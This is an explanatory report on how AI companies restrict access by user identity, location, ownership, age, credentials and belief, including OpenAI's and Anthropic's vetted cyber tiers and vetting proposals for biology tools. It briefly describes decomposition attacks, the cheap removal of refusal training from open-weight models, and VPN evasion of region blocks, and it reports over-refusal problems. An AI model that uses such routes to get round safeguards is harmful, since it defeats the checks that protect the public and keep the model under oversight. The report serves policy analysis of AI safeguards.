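# Should access to AI depend on who the user is or what they believe?

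## What is the difference between restricting a request and restricting a person?

Companies that run AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, set limits on what those models will do. Most of these limits are content-based restrictions, which depend on what a user asks for or what the model produces. A refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, applies to every user. An identity-based restriction depends on a fact about the user, such as nationality, age, employer or credentials. In 2026 both companies combine the two, most visibly in computer security, where they give vetted professionals help that they refuse to everyone else.

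Affiliation-based restrictions are identity-based restrictions that apply to people who belong to a group, company or state, or whose employer belongs to one. Belief-based restrictions depend on the user's political, religious or moral opinions. Both differ from plain identity checks, though people often confuse them. A company can confirm that a passport is genuine without learning anything about what its holder thinks.

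### Where a restriction can act

The innermost restriction is the model's own refusal to carry out all or part of a request. Developers train the model to refuse by showing it examples of good responses and rewarding it for the kind that reviewers prefer. Some requests that should be refused still get through, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls reliable refusal an unsolved technical problem.

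A company can place a filter around a model. The filter, usually called a classifier, is separate AI software that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It can also send requests to another model. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Anthropic set up Claude Fable 5 so that some high-risk security and biology requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

Figures from OpenAI show how separate a model's filters are from its own refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced security requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading general model, completed 1.5 percent of them with the filters on. It completed 2.0 percent in the Daybreak Blue tier, where OpenAI removed the filters for approved users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained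 to refuse less and offered only in the stricter Daybreak Red tier, completed 95.0 percent. Removing the filters alone made almost no difference on this test because the general model still declined. Since the test used advanced requests, the gap is no guide to everyday work such as code review.

More broadly, a company can suspend an account, which stops all its owner's later requests, or block a whole region. Anthropic can ban accounts that fail an identity check or connect from unsupported locations, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. A company can also run a separate tier for vetted users, known as trusted access. The tier may offer the same model with looser filters or a different model, as Daybreak Blue and Red did.

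Every place to apply a restriction, except the model's own refusal, requires a company between the user and the model. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers the developer has published, no company can suspend their account, filter their requests or check who they are. Anyone with those numbers can also cheaply undo the model's refusal training, according to *Demonstrating Restraint*.

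Users often cannot tell which layer of an AI system blocked their request. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a magazine article and a think-tank report on the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced summaries. El Touny thought the developer had blocked the material, but the message did not identify who had blocked it or why. The restriction appears to have been based on content, and it made it harder for someone to read published journalism.

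### Seven grounds for a restriction

Wherever it acts, a restriction needs a ground: the fact that triggers it. Seven grounds cover nearly every case.

| Ground | What the rule turns on | Evidence it needs | How easily a user can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | What the user asks for or the model produces | The text itself | There is no personal fact to fake, but a user can disguise a request or split it up |
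| Stated intention | The purpose the user gives | The user's word | Very easily |
| Past conduct | What the user has already done on the service | Logs tied to an account | The record is hard to alter; a new account escapes it unless the company checks identities |
| Verified credential | A qualification or role that a third party confirms | Identity document plus certificate, registry entry or published work | With difficulty, though people can lend or steal a verified account |
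| Legal status | Age, nationality or location | Identity document; network address for location | With difficulty against a document check, easily against a typed birth date or a network address |
| Affiliation | Membership of, employment by or ownership by a group, company or state | Company email, business register, ownership records | Hard to invent, easier to conceal |
| Belief | Political, religious or moral opinions | What the user says, or what someone infers from it | Very easily, by saying nothing |

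Safety systems already try to infer a user's purpose from the conversation. But Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that an attacker can fabricate a respectable purpose, because the user supplies the whole conversation. Claiming a good purpose is therefore almost no evidence of having one, while a stated bad purpose is stronger evidence because few people have a reason to claim one falsely. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which sets rules for the company's vetted security users, prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent in every tier.

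A company observes a user's past conduct directly, unlike the other facts about them, which is why Anthropic normally requires vetted users to let it retain their data. Conduct is easy to confuse with belief. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that Anthropic had found misuse by spyware vendors, state-sponsored propaganda groups and "politically motivated individuals". Suspending those individuals for the misuse would restrict them because of their conduct, while suspending other people for sharing their politics would restrict them because of their beliefs.

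A credential is harder to fake than a user's own claim because someone else issues it. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house team that tests its employer's systems by attacking them must also name its leader and show professional certificates, public work or a redacted test report. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough.

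Nationality, which is a legal status, also differs from affiliation, such as working for a country's government. A rule aimed at a hostile state could restrict either its passport holders or its government's employees, and restricting passport holders would affect far more people.

No authority certifies what people believe, so a company that wanted to act on users' beliefs would have to question them or draw inferences from what they write. Anthropic's list of what applicants should prepare includes nothing about opinions. Even without a rule, a user's beliefs could still matter if a model changed its answers after the user mentioned a political view in passing. Researchers test for this by sending the same request with different stated backgrounds.

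### One request under all seven grounds

Suppose a user uploads the code of a widely used web server and asks a model to find a security flaw in it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses nearly the same request as its example of ambiguity, because the user might be about to repair the software or break into it. Such a dual-use request is harmless from most people but dangerous from a few.

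Whether a request is allowed depends partly on what it asks for. Anthropic sorted security requests to Claude Fable 5 into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Fixing an already identified flaw was benign. Finding a flaw that other models or tools could also find was low-risk, and Anthropic expected to allow many such requests while blocking a large fraction out of caution. Finding a flaw that other widely available models could not find was high-risk, as was writing an exploit, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic intended its filters to block both. Whether a request to find a flaw was allowed therefore depended on how hard the flaw was to find, which the user can hardly know before asking.

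A stated good intention changes little, because anyone can type "This is my company's server" whether or not it is true. But an AI should refuse anyone who says "I want to get into a hospital's records." Past conduct can also count against a user. If someone used an account last week to try to spread malware, the AI company has reason to refuse that user's requests or suspend the account, even without knowing the person's name.

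A verified credential makes the most difference when it is used to allow more requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows replies to identical prompts from users with different levels of access. The default GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for a published flaw in web software and offered ways to detect the flaw. With the access OpenAI gives verified defenders, the same model wrote the exploit but declined to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is open to a smaller group under stronger checks, took on that task. OpenAI chose these examples to advertise the scheme, so they illustrate its design but do not measure how consistently it works.

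Legal status affects eligibility more than risk. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, so a 17-year-old who maintains the server software gets the ordinary answer. Nationality and location aren't evidence about the server either, although a law may require a company to act on them. Affiliation can matter a good deal, because a job with the firm that operates the server is decent evidence of permission to test it. OpenAI accepts applications for Daybreak Red only from organisations.

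A user's politics or religion should not affect the help an AI gives. If a socialist and a libertarian maintain the same server, they need the same bug fixed. The case is harder when a user praises attacks on power stations and then asks about the software that runs the stations. The praise matters somewhat, but only because it suggests a purpose for the request, and most people with fierce opinions never announce a plan.

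Facts about a user matter when they bear on whether that user has permission to do the work. For high-risk security work, Anthropic asks "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A user's credentials and employer are relevant to that question in a way that their beliefs are not. Yet authorisation covers a particular person's access to a particular machine, so no certificate can establish it. A qualified tester has no more right than anyone else to attack a stranger's server, and OpenAI forbids vetted users to test systems that they neither own nor have explicit permission to examine. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this still largely relies on the user's word.

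### The dual-use problem and its opposite

The same request can come from someone with a legitimate purpose or someone who intends harm, a problem Wybitul calls the dual-use dilemma. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) traces the term to Miller and Selgelid in 2007. In Wybitul's example, a user asks which features of viruses' surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The user might be a vaccine researcher or someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system, and a rule based only on the text must treat both the same way. Refusing turns away the researcher, which Wybitul calls an over-refusal, while answering helps the attacker, an under-refusal. Making the rule stricter or looser reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

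An attacker can deliberately break a plainly harmful request, such as how to alter a virus so that it evades immunity, into a series of mundane questions that an AI will answer one by one. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Better defences against trick prompts do not help much, because none of the questions is a trick prompt.

Over-refusals are also a problem. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's security partners had been refused answers to dual-use questions. Anthropic knowingly accepts such errors. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work". Wybitul proposes keeping the content categories and opening the sensitive ones to verified users.

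Rules about people bring a different kind of error, since they can penalise somebody who has done nothing. Suppose that in a group of a million people, one in 10,000 would misuse a model, ten times the rate elsewhere. Although that statistical difference is real, excluding the group to stop those 100 people would also shut out the 999,900 others, 99.99 percent of the group, who would not misuse the model.

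Checking people one by one avoids that problem but creates others. Wybitul concedes that legitimate researchers will lose out if their country does not offer the required certificate. Identity checks can also be difficult for disabled people. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), which examines how blind and low-vision people cope with government identity checks, describes a participant who needed an AI tool to confirm that he had photographed his ID correctly. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's scheme to the know-your-customer (KYC) checks banks use to establish who their clients are, and observes that offensive security research can no longer come from an anonymous account.

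For some people the harm is small. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's system blocked a defensive researcher in the morning and the company approved them about three hours later. The newsletter considers the block correct, and guesses that early approvals went to people with public work tied to a specific organisation, which a beginner is unlikely to have. A wrong judgement about who a user is affects every later request until somebody corrects it, whereas a wrongly refused question deprives the user of only one answer.

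### Unlocking and withholding

The harm from such a mistake depends on what the person loses. Some identity-based rules give certain users more than the ordinary service, while others take away some or all of it. A security researcher whom Anthropic turns down for vetted access can keep using the general models and apply again after seven days, but a person under a regional block or an account ban cannot even get help with a cover letter. The same ground can be used for either kind of rule. A tester can get into Daybreak Red because of their employer's name, and under another rule an accountant could lose the whole service because of the nationality of their employer's owner.

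The boundary between restricting a request and restricting a person can move, because companies decide what the ordinary service includes. An independent researcher with Daybreak Blue approval gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but only the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. To get fewer refusals on Astra, OpenAI requires Red, a tier that individuals cannot apply for. The researcher has kept their existing access but fallen behind colleagues at large firms.

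Governments can also shift the boundary. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, and Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest security model. Approved customers gained access and the rest kept the models they already had, so compared with the day before, this was unlocking. But to a company whose competitors were on the list, it would have felt much more like withholding.

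## Which AI restrictions already depend on who the user is?

The largest AI companies already have rules about where their users are, how old they are, whether a government has sanctioned them and, for business users, who owns them. Most of these rules are in country lists, contracts and export clauses rather than in usage policies. Enforcement ranges from relying on a promise users make by signing up to checking their passports on camera.

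### Location

OpenAI lists the countries and territories where it supports its API, the interface that lets other software use its models. It warns that it may block or suspend accounts that access the API from anywhere else. Afghanistan is on the list, while ChatGPT is unavailable in China, so the list is not a ranking of governments.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms* both require customers to follow its Supported Regions Policy for Claude. Its *Usage Policy* lists a breach of that policy as abuse of the platform, alongside spam and stolen payment methods. A student in Beijing who asks Claude for help with an essay therefore breaks the rules whatever the essay is about. According to a copy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, Meta's terms for its Model API also forbid use in any country Meta has not approved.

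Location rules are easy to get round. RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* notes that some people in China reach ChatGPT or Claude through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. These rules probably stop casual users more reliably than they stop well-funded laboratories.

### Ownership

Companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy Claude, but Anthropic found that some groups still used it through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 5 September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Under that rule, a software firm in Munich cannot use Claude if a Shanghai company owns 51 percent of it. The ban also covers access through cloud providers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled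 by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

Anthropic described its target more broadly than its 50 percent ownership threshold suggests. Its statement, quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), refers to companies whose ownership structures "subject them to control" from places where Anthropic does not sell. Majority owners usually control a company, but an investor with 40 percent and the right to appoint directors may have control that a passive majority owner would not. An advantage of the 50 percent threshold is that official records can often show whether a company meets it.

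US sanctions law has a similar ownership threshold. The Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned persons own at least half of it. But the government has already singled out those owners, whereas under Anthropic's rule the owner only needs to be headquartered in a country the rule excludes.

Anthropic's main concern was that subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that ended up serving hostile armed forces and intelligence services. It argued that governments such as China's can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence agencies, regardless of what a foreign subsidiary's staff want. Anthropic also worried about distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs.

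An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would lose the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", at a time when investors valued it at $183 billion. Accepting that loss is some evidence that Anthropic believed its security argument, but it isn't conclusive, because the company also gains commercially if Chinese competitors cannot learn from its models.

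A year later, three US security agencies supported the concern about distillation. On 8 September 2026 they accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). But the advisory offers limited support for the ownership rule. Those three companies have their headquarters in China, so Anthropic's location rule had barred them before September 2025. If they distilled Claude after that, they got past an existing ban. Extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries would have helped only if they were working through subsidiaries.

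Both OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict distillation directly, regardless of who owns the customer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid anyone to use its models or their outputs to produce training material for a competing model. The ban extends to grading answers and choosing which data to keep, even if someone else trains the resulting model. Anthropic forbids customers to train AI models on Claude's outputs without permission, or to resell access through unauthorised services. Violations are hard to detect because a batch of requests to grade answers might be ordinary model evaluation, which OpenAI allows, or preparation for training a rival model.

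That difficulty is the best argument for using ownership, which is visible, as a proxy for conduct that a company cannot see. But the proxy is crude. A 50 percent ownership test covers the accountants at a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner, though they have probably never distilled a model, and it misses a firm that a Chinese investor controls through a 45 percent stake.

The rule's targets also lose little if they have a good substitute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, released a kit for moving from Claude to its own cheaper model within hours of the news. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China, thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest because the affected groups were already choosing local models.

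The argument about compulsion is stronger than the one about distillation, because a government could later force an owner to act, and a clean record cannot rule that out. But it supports withholding the most dangerous capabilities more strongly than withholding help with a spreadsheet, and Anthropic's rule withholds both.

### Identity checks on ordinary accounts

To apply a rule about ownership, a company needs to know who its customers are. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some ordinary Claude users to prove their identity through Persona Identities, a verification firm. The checks apply to "a few use cases", according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. That is narrower than the opening claim of TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*, which told readers they would soon need ID to use Claude. Anthropic may ask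 for verification when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during a routine check of the platform, or for other safety and compliance reasons, a category broad enough to cover almost anyone.

Individuals must provide photo ID and may also need to take a selfie, as vetted security users do. Anthropic does not accept scans, digital IDs or student cards. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, which would help Anthropic find out who owns it.

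Persona holds the images. Anthropic can view them, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them or use them to train models. It first promises to use the data only to confirm who a user is, but later says it also uses them to meet its legal and safety obligations. This matters because a passport shows its holder's nationality and date of birth as well as a name. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Sub-processors* lists a second company, Yoti in the United Kingdom, that receives identity-related data about users of Claude's consumer plans.

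*Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, lists several grounds for banning a user after an identity check, including being under age and having opened the account from an unsupported location. Neither ground depends on what the person did with Claude. Forrester expects the checks to reduce attacks and make it easier to track what users do. It also expects some customers to switch to companies that don't check identity, or to run a model on their own computers. It sees no need for strong identity checks on simple questions.

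Unsuccessful applicants lose less under OpenAI's arrangement. *API Organization Verification* says that people who are not approved can keep the access they already have, so the check only unlocks extra products and models. Mistakes may be harder to correct, though, because OpenAI's staff cannot manually override a result and the company gives no further details about individual decisions. Some applicants may be able to retry or appeal, but OpenAI does not promise this to everyone.

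OpenAI also requires an ID from one of its supported countries and territories. This makes access depend indirectly on nationality, because a person living in Paris whose only ID is a passport from an unsupported country would fail the check. OpenAI reduces this effect by also accepting residence permits and employment authorisation cards.

### Age

AI companies set different minimum ages for users. Anthropic requires consumers to be at least 18, or older where local law says so. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, let people use the chatbot Grok from age 13 if a parent or guardian agrees. OpenAI also admits teenagers, and its policies forbid using its tools to expose them to graphic sexual or violent content.

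A minimum age has little effect if nobody checks users' ages. In January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that Grok's website did not check ages, while its mobile app relied on users to state their own age. Teenagers could easily reach the adult version, including companions designed for erotic role-play. By October, SpaceXSI's terms described age checks for Australia, where users may not get adult material until the company can establish that they are 18. Elsewhere, SpaceXSI promises controls for minors "as required by applicable law", so the protection a 15-year-old gets may depend on the country.

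OpenAI relies partly on age prediction. Since January 2026 it has estimated whether a ChatGPT account belongs to a minor, using signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day when it is active. An account that appears to belong to a minor gets a more restricted service. Adults whose habits resemble a teenager's may be misjudged, but they can recover full access through an identity check. Most adults never have to show a document, but OpenAI analyses how all of them behave.

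Laws account for much of the difference between countries. Grok's checks in Australia come with special terms tied to that country's Online Safety Act. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Because this duty applies only when the operator knows the user is a minor, it gives operators less reason to find out users' ages than a duty to check would. However, mandatory age checks raise constitutional questions about free speech in the United States.

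### Sanctions and real names

Sanctions clauses can exclude people for facts they cannot change. SpaceXSI makes each Grok user promise that they are not on the US Treasury's list of sanctioned persons, which includes designated terrorists and terrorist organisations. The user must also promise not to be "located in, a national or resident of" any country under US sanctions or embargoes. Read literally, this bars an Iranian citizen who has lived in Toronto for 20 years from using Grok, even to plan a holiday. But SpaceXSI's terms don't describe any nationality check, so the clause probably matters most when the company already has another reason to look at an account. The US government's order of June 2026, which restricted AI models by nationality, went much further.

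Other companies' clauses are narrower. Meta's Model API customers must promise that neither they nor their users are targets of trade restrictions that would bar them from using the service. Under that wording, the Iranian in Toronto can use Meta's models unless a law forbids it. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to obey export laws but don't mention nationality.

None of this is a rule against belonging to a terrorist group. The Treasury lists organisations and named individuals, so an ordinary member who is not named could truthfully promise not to be on the list, even if their organisation is.

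China requires AI providers to verify users' identities, which American companies do only in particular cases. Its Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis, in force since January 2023, cover software that generates text as well as images and sound. Providers must verify users through, for example, a mobile number or an identity card number, and must not let unverified people publish through the service. Chinese mobile numbers are registered to an identity document, so logging in with a code sent by text message is enough to link a chat to a person. The rule does not exclude anyone for their opinions, but users who know that officials could trace a question about a banned subject may decide not to ask it, and this mostly affects people whose views the government dislikes.

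### What usage policies say about extremism

The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI restrict what people do with the companies' models. None of them excludes a user for belief alone or for belonging to an extremist group.

OpenAI forbids using its services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids generating or distributing content that facilitates violent extremism, terrorism, hatred or hate speech, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Meta's (2026) rules for developers working with its AI glasses bar engaging in or promoting unlawful activity such as "violence or terrorism". Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers one of its open-weight models, uses the same phrase. SpaceXSI's (2026) Grok policy prohibits critically harming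 human life or promoting such harm, "including pro-terrorist activities".

| Company | Acts it bars | Support for an organisation | Membership or opinion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Using the service for terrorism or violence | Not mentioned | Not barred |
| Anthropic | Inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour | Barred if it is "material support" | Not barred |
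| Google | Generating or distributing content that facilitates violent extremism, terrorism or hatred | Not mentioned | Not barred |
| Meta | Engaging in or promoting violence or terrorism | Not mentioned | Not barred |
| SpaceXSI | Critically harming human life or promoting such harm | Not mentioned | Not barred |

Anthropic comes closest to an affiliation-based restriction. Its policy forbids using Claude to give "material support" to organisations linked to terrorism, violent extremism or hateful behaviour, or to "individuals associated with" any of these. The rule depends on the recipient's affiliation rather than the user's. Someone with no such ties would break it by using Claude to fix an armed group's payroll software. A member of that group who wants help with a child's maths homework does not obviously break it, though a strict reader could treat almost any help to a member as support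 for an associated individual.

The word "promote" also brings the policies close to restricting opinion. A user who tells a model that a violent movement was right, then asks for a soup recipe, has not used the model to promote anything. If the same user asks for a recruitment poster, the ban applies, as it would for a user with no political views. A persuasive essay defending a past armed uprising is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the essay says and how the user means to use it, but a reviewer can consider both without deciding what the user believes.

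The companies' descriptions of enforcement fit this reading. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* refers to automated systems and human reviewers that look for "activity and behavior that suggest misuse". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may revoke access when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence. Both documents describe intended practice, so they cannot rule out that a reviewer might treat a user's politics as a warning sign.

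The usage policies make some exceptions based on who the customer is, usually to give them more freedom. OpenAI can approve particular partners, based partly on who they are, for national-security or police work that it otherwise prohibits. Anthropic can adjust its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. Both companies also offer access tiers for vetted users working in security and biology.

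A company has not promised to ignore users' beliefs just because its policy doesn't mention them. Anthropic forbids users to practise or promote discrimination based on protected attributes, and its examples include religion and national origin but not political opinion. That rule governs what customers do with Claude and does not limit Anthropic's choice of customers. The companies keep wide discretion over whom they serve. SpaceXSI can suspend a user for any reason, or none, where the law permits. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Anthropic forbids consumers to engage in conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to harm, including harm to its reputation. A company that wanted to drop a notorious user could try to rely on powers like these without changing its policy on extremism.

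## What can identity checks and vetted access achieve?

How much vetted access achieves depends on what the check reveals about a person and on how long people who never apply remain unable to get the capability.

### From a passport to an answer

Suppose a virologist wants a model's help with the surface proteins of a virus. She first proves who she is, usually by photographing her passport and taking a selfie. She then proves her role, perhaps with a biosafety certificate. The company permits her account to receive virology output but leaves its other limits in place. It then monitors whether her requests fit the research she described. If they don't, the company can withdraw the permission, and because it knows her name, she can't easily start again with a new account.

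Wybitul describes in detail how an AI company could match credentials to categories of output. Experts would sort a field's knowledge by risk, and the company would choose a check for each category. In Wybitul's example, anyone could ask about the basic biology of pathogens. Protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than $2 per user and mainly creates a record for investigators, while a certificate is evidence of training.

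These categories need to be finer than the ones regulators use, which mostly cover whole organisms or compounds. Producing a dangerous germ involves obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and running special equipment. Wybitul proposes that experts rate each part by how often it is used for harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since its schedules list the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. But some knowledge may be hard to separate into harmless and harmful parts, because every part of it is also essential to harmless work.

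When the model writes an answer, software classifies the answer and looks up the user's credentials. If the software classifies it as restricted with high confidence, the user gets a refusal that names the check they would need to pass. If the classification is uncertain, the company can log the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it.

An ordinary filter could do this sorting, but filters are often less capable than the models they monitor, and attackers exploit that gap. Wybitul's more speculative idea is to confine each field's sensitive knowledge to a small module inside the model. Outside software would detect when the virology module switched on and stop the answer if the user lacked permission. If an attacker tricked the model into leaving the module off, the model couldn't use that knowledge in its answer. Wybitul has not tested this design.

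Wybitul argues that offering a check where a model already refuses can only help, since users who ignore it are no worse off. That is true at first, but once professional users can get past a bad refusal by passing the check, the company will hear fewer complaints about it and have less reason to fix it for everyone else.

Putting a check in front of answers that a model now gives freely has a more obvious downside. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. But the burden would be uneven, since a microbiology student might face the check several times a day and most other users never would.

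### Vouching for biologists

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that software can't sort the outputs of AI tools that design proteins and genomes by risk, because it can't recognise the risky ones. Users can get round keyword filters. Comparing a new sequence with those of known pathogens catches close copies but misses the novel designs that the tools are meant to produce. Nobody can yet predict reliably from a sequence whether a protein will be toxic or help cause disease.

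This objection is weaker against Wybitul's scheme than it first appears, because recognising that a written question concerns virology is much easier than predicting what an unfamiliar protein will do in a body. But a company that runs a design tool can tell little from the content, so Feldman and colleagues would rely mainly on who the user is.

Under a proposal published in February 2026, a researcher would apply for access through a university, hospital, company laboratory or similar institution, which would confirm the person's identity and role and vouch for the project. The company running the tool would keep a list of institutions it trusts. It would set a low bar for access to a small protein model and a much higher one for a system that designs whole genomes. It would also turn away anyone convicted under laws against biological weapons and anyone on government lists of sanctioned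 people, terrorist groups and restricted companies.

A second tier screens the tool's outputs and compares them with the purpose the researcher declared. If the tool generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, a reviewer can let the work continue when the declared purpose is an influenza vaccine, but has a reason to investigate when it is a study of mitochondria. This comparison makes imperfect screening more useful, because the screening no longer has to determine whether a sequence is dangerous. The third tier looks for suspicious patterns over months, and a person must review the case before the company suspends anyone.

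American laboratories already work under a similar arrangement for dangerous germs. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the government decides which agents to regulate and who may never handle them, while registered institutions control day-to-day access. This precedent suggests that institutions can do this kind of vetting, although laboratory samples are easier to guard than logins.

Feldman and colleagues concede that a hostile state could set up a front institution, and that a patient insider with a real job would be hard to catch. They expect the scheme to work best against people acting alone. The harshest part of the scheme is a shared list, which would let every company exclude a user whom one company had banned. This would stop banned users from moving to another company's tool, but one company's mistake could shut someone out of much of the field, and the proposal leaves appeals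 to each company. The proposal also treats an institution's refusal to sponsor an outsider as a sign of risk, when the institution may have had nobody free to supervise them.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

The most developed schemes in use are in computer security. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for security work at the time. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a few invited teams could request more permissive models. Both groups were still prohibited from stealing data or spreading malware.

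OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the company would expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could help analysts examine compiled software without its source code. OpenAI promised to use "clear, objective criteria" to decide who qualified, and to automate the decisions over time. It did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios quoted Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, as telling reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

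Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named some of the organisations that had joined. Most were large banks, such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, or big technology and security companies, such as Cisco and CrowdStrike. Smaller specialists, including Trail of Bits, received some of the $10 million in credits OpenAI had set aside for defenders. The list identifies some early members, but it is poor evidence of who gets access overall because OpenAI chose the names for an announcement.

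To verify individuals, OpenAI checks a government ID, runs know-your-customer checks and looks at signals such as the state of the person's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The scheme has since become Daybreak, which has Blue and Red tiers. OpenAI bases approval partly on the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor is hard to reconcile with clear, objective criteria. A bank with 500 security staff meets it easily, but it's unclear whether a hobbyist who maintains one obscure software library does.

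Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves its holder is present at login. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI moved the deadline for existing members from 1 September 2026 to 1 October. Members without a key lose their extra access but keep ChatGPT. Organisations follow separate rules.

Approved users still have some requests refused. They have to switch Daybreak on, and some safeguards apply even in the Red tier. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent of the advanced requests in a test, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3 percent. Researchers who had passed the strictest checks had complained about the older model's persistent refusals.

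### Anthropic's narrower start

In April, while OpenAI was opening its scheme to thousands of people, Axios reported that Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered a wide release too dangerous because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

The difference was smaller by autumn. Since October, Anthropic has included newer Mythos models in every tier of its Cyber Verification Program, so an independent bug hunter can apply to use one for defensive work.

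| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, reviewing code, checking fixes | Paid plan and hardware key for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Multi-factor login |
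| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests | Background checks; at most 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer systems | Review with the US government; at most 25 users |

The permissions are limited to particular subjects as well as particular users. Users whom Anthropic approves for security work still face the same biology safeguards, which is how Wybitul's categories are supposed to work.

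In October Anthropic also published reasons why an organisation might not get access. Some concern the applicant's work, such as a business that falls outside defence. Others concern local law, the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share its access, and whether it mainly serves armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. Two testing firms with equal skills and clean records could therefore get different answers because of where they operate or who hires them. This second group of reasons restricts access by affiliation, in a scheme otherwise based on credentials. Such restrictions are easier to defend here than in Anthropic's ban on foreign-owned customers, which also covers harmless uses.

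### What a check can establish

A document check shows that a real person with a particular name controls an account. A company email address or a business register can show where that person works. Biometric Update distinguishes both from a hardware key, which makes it harder for a thief to log in to a verified account.

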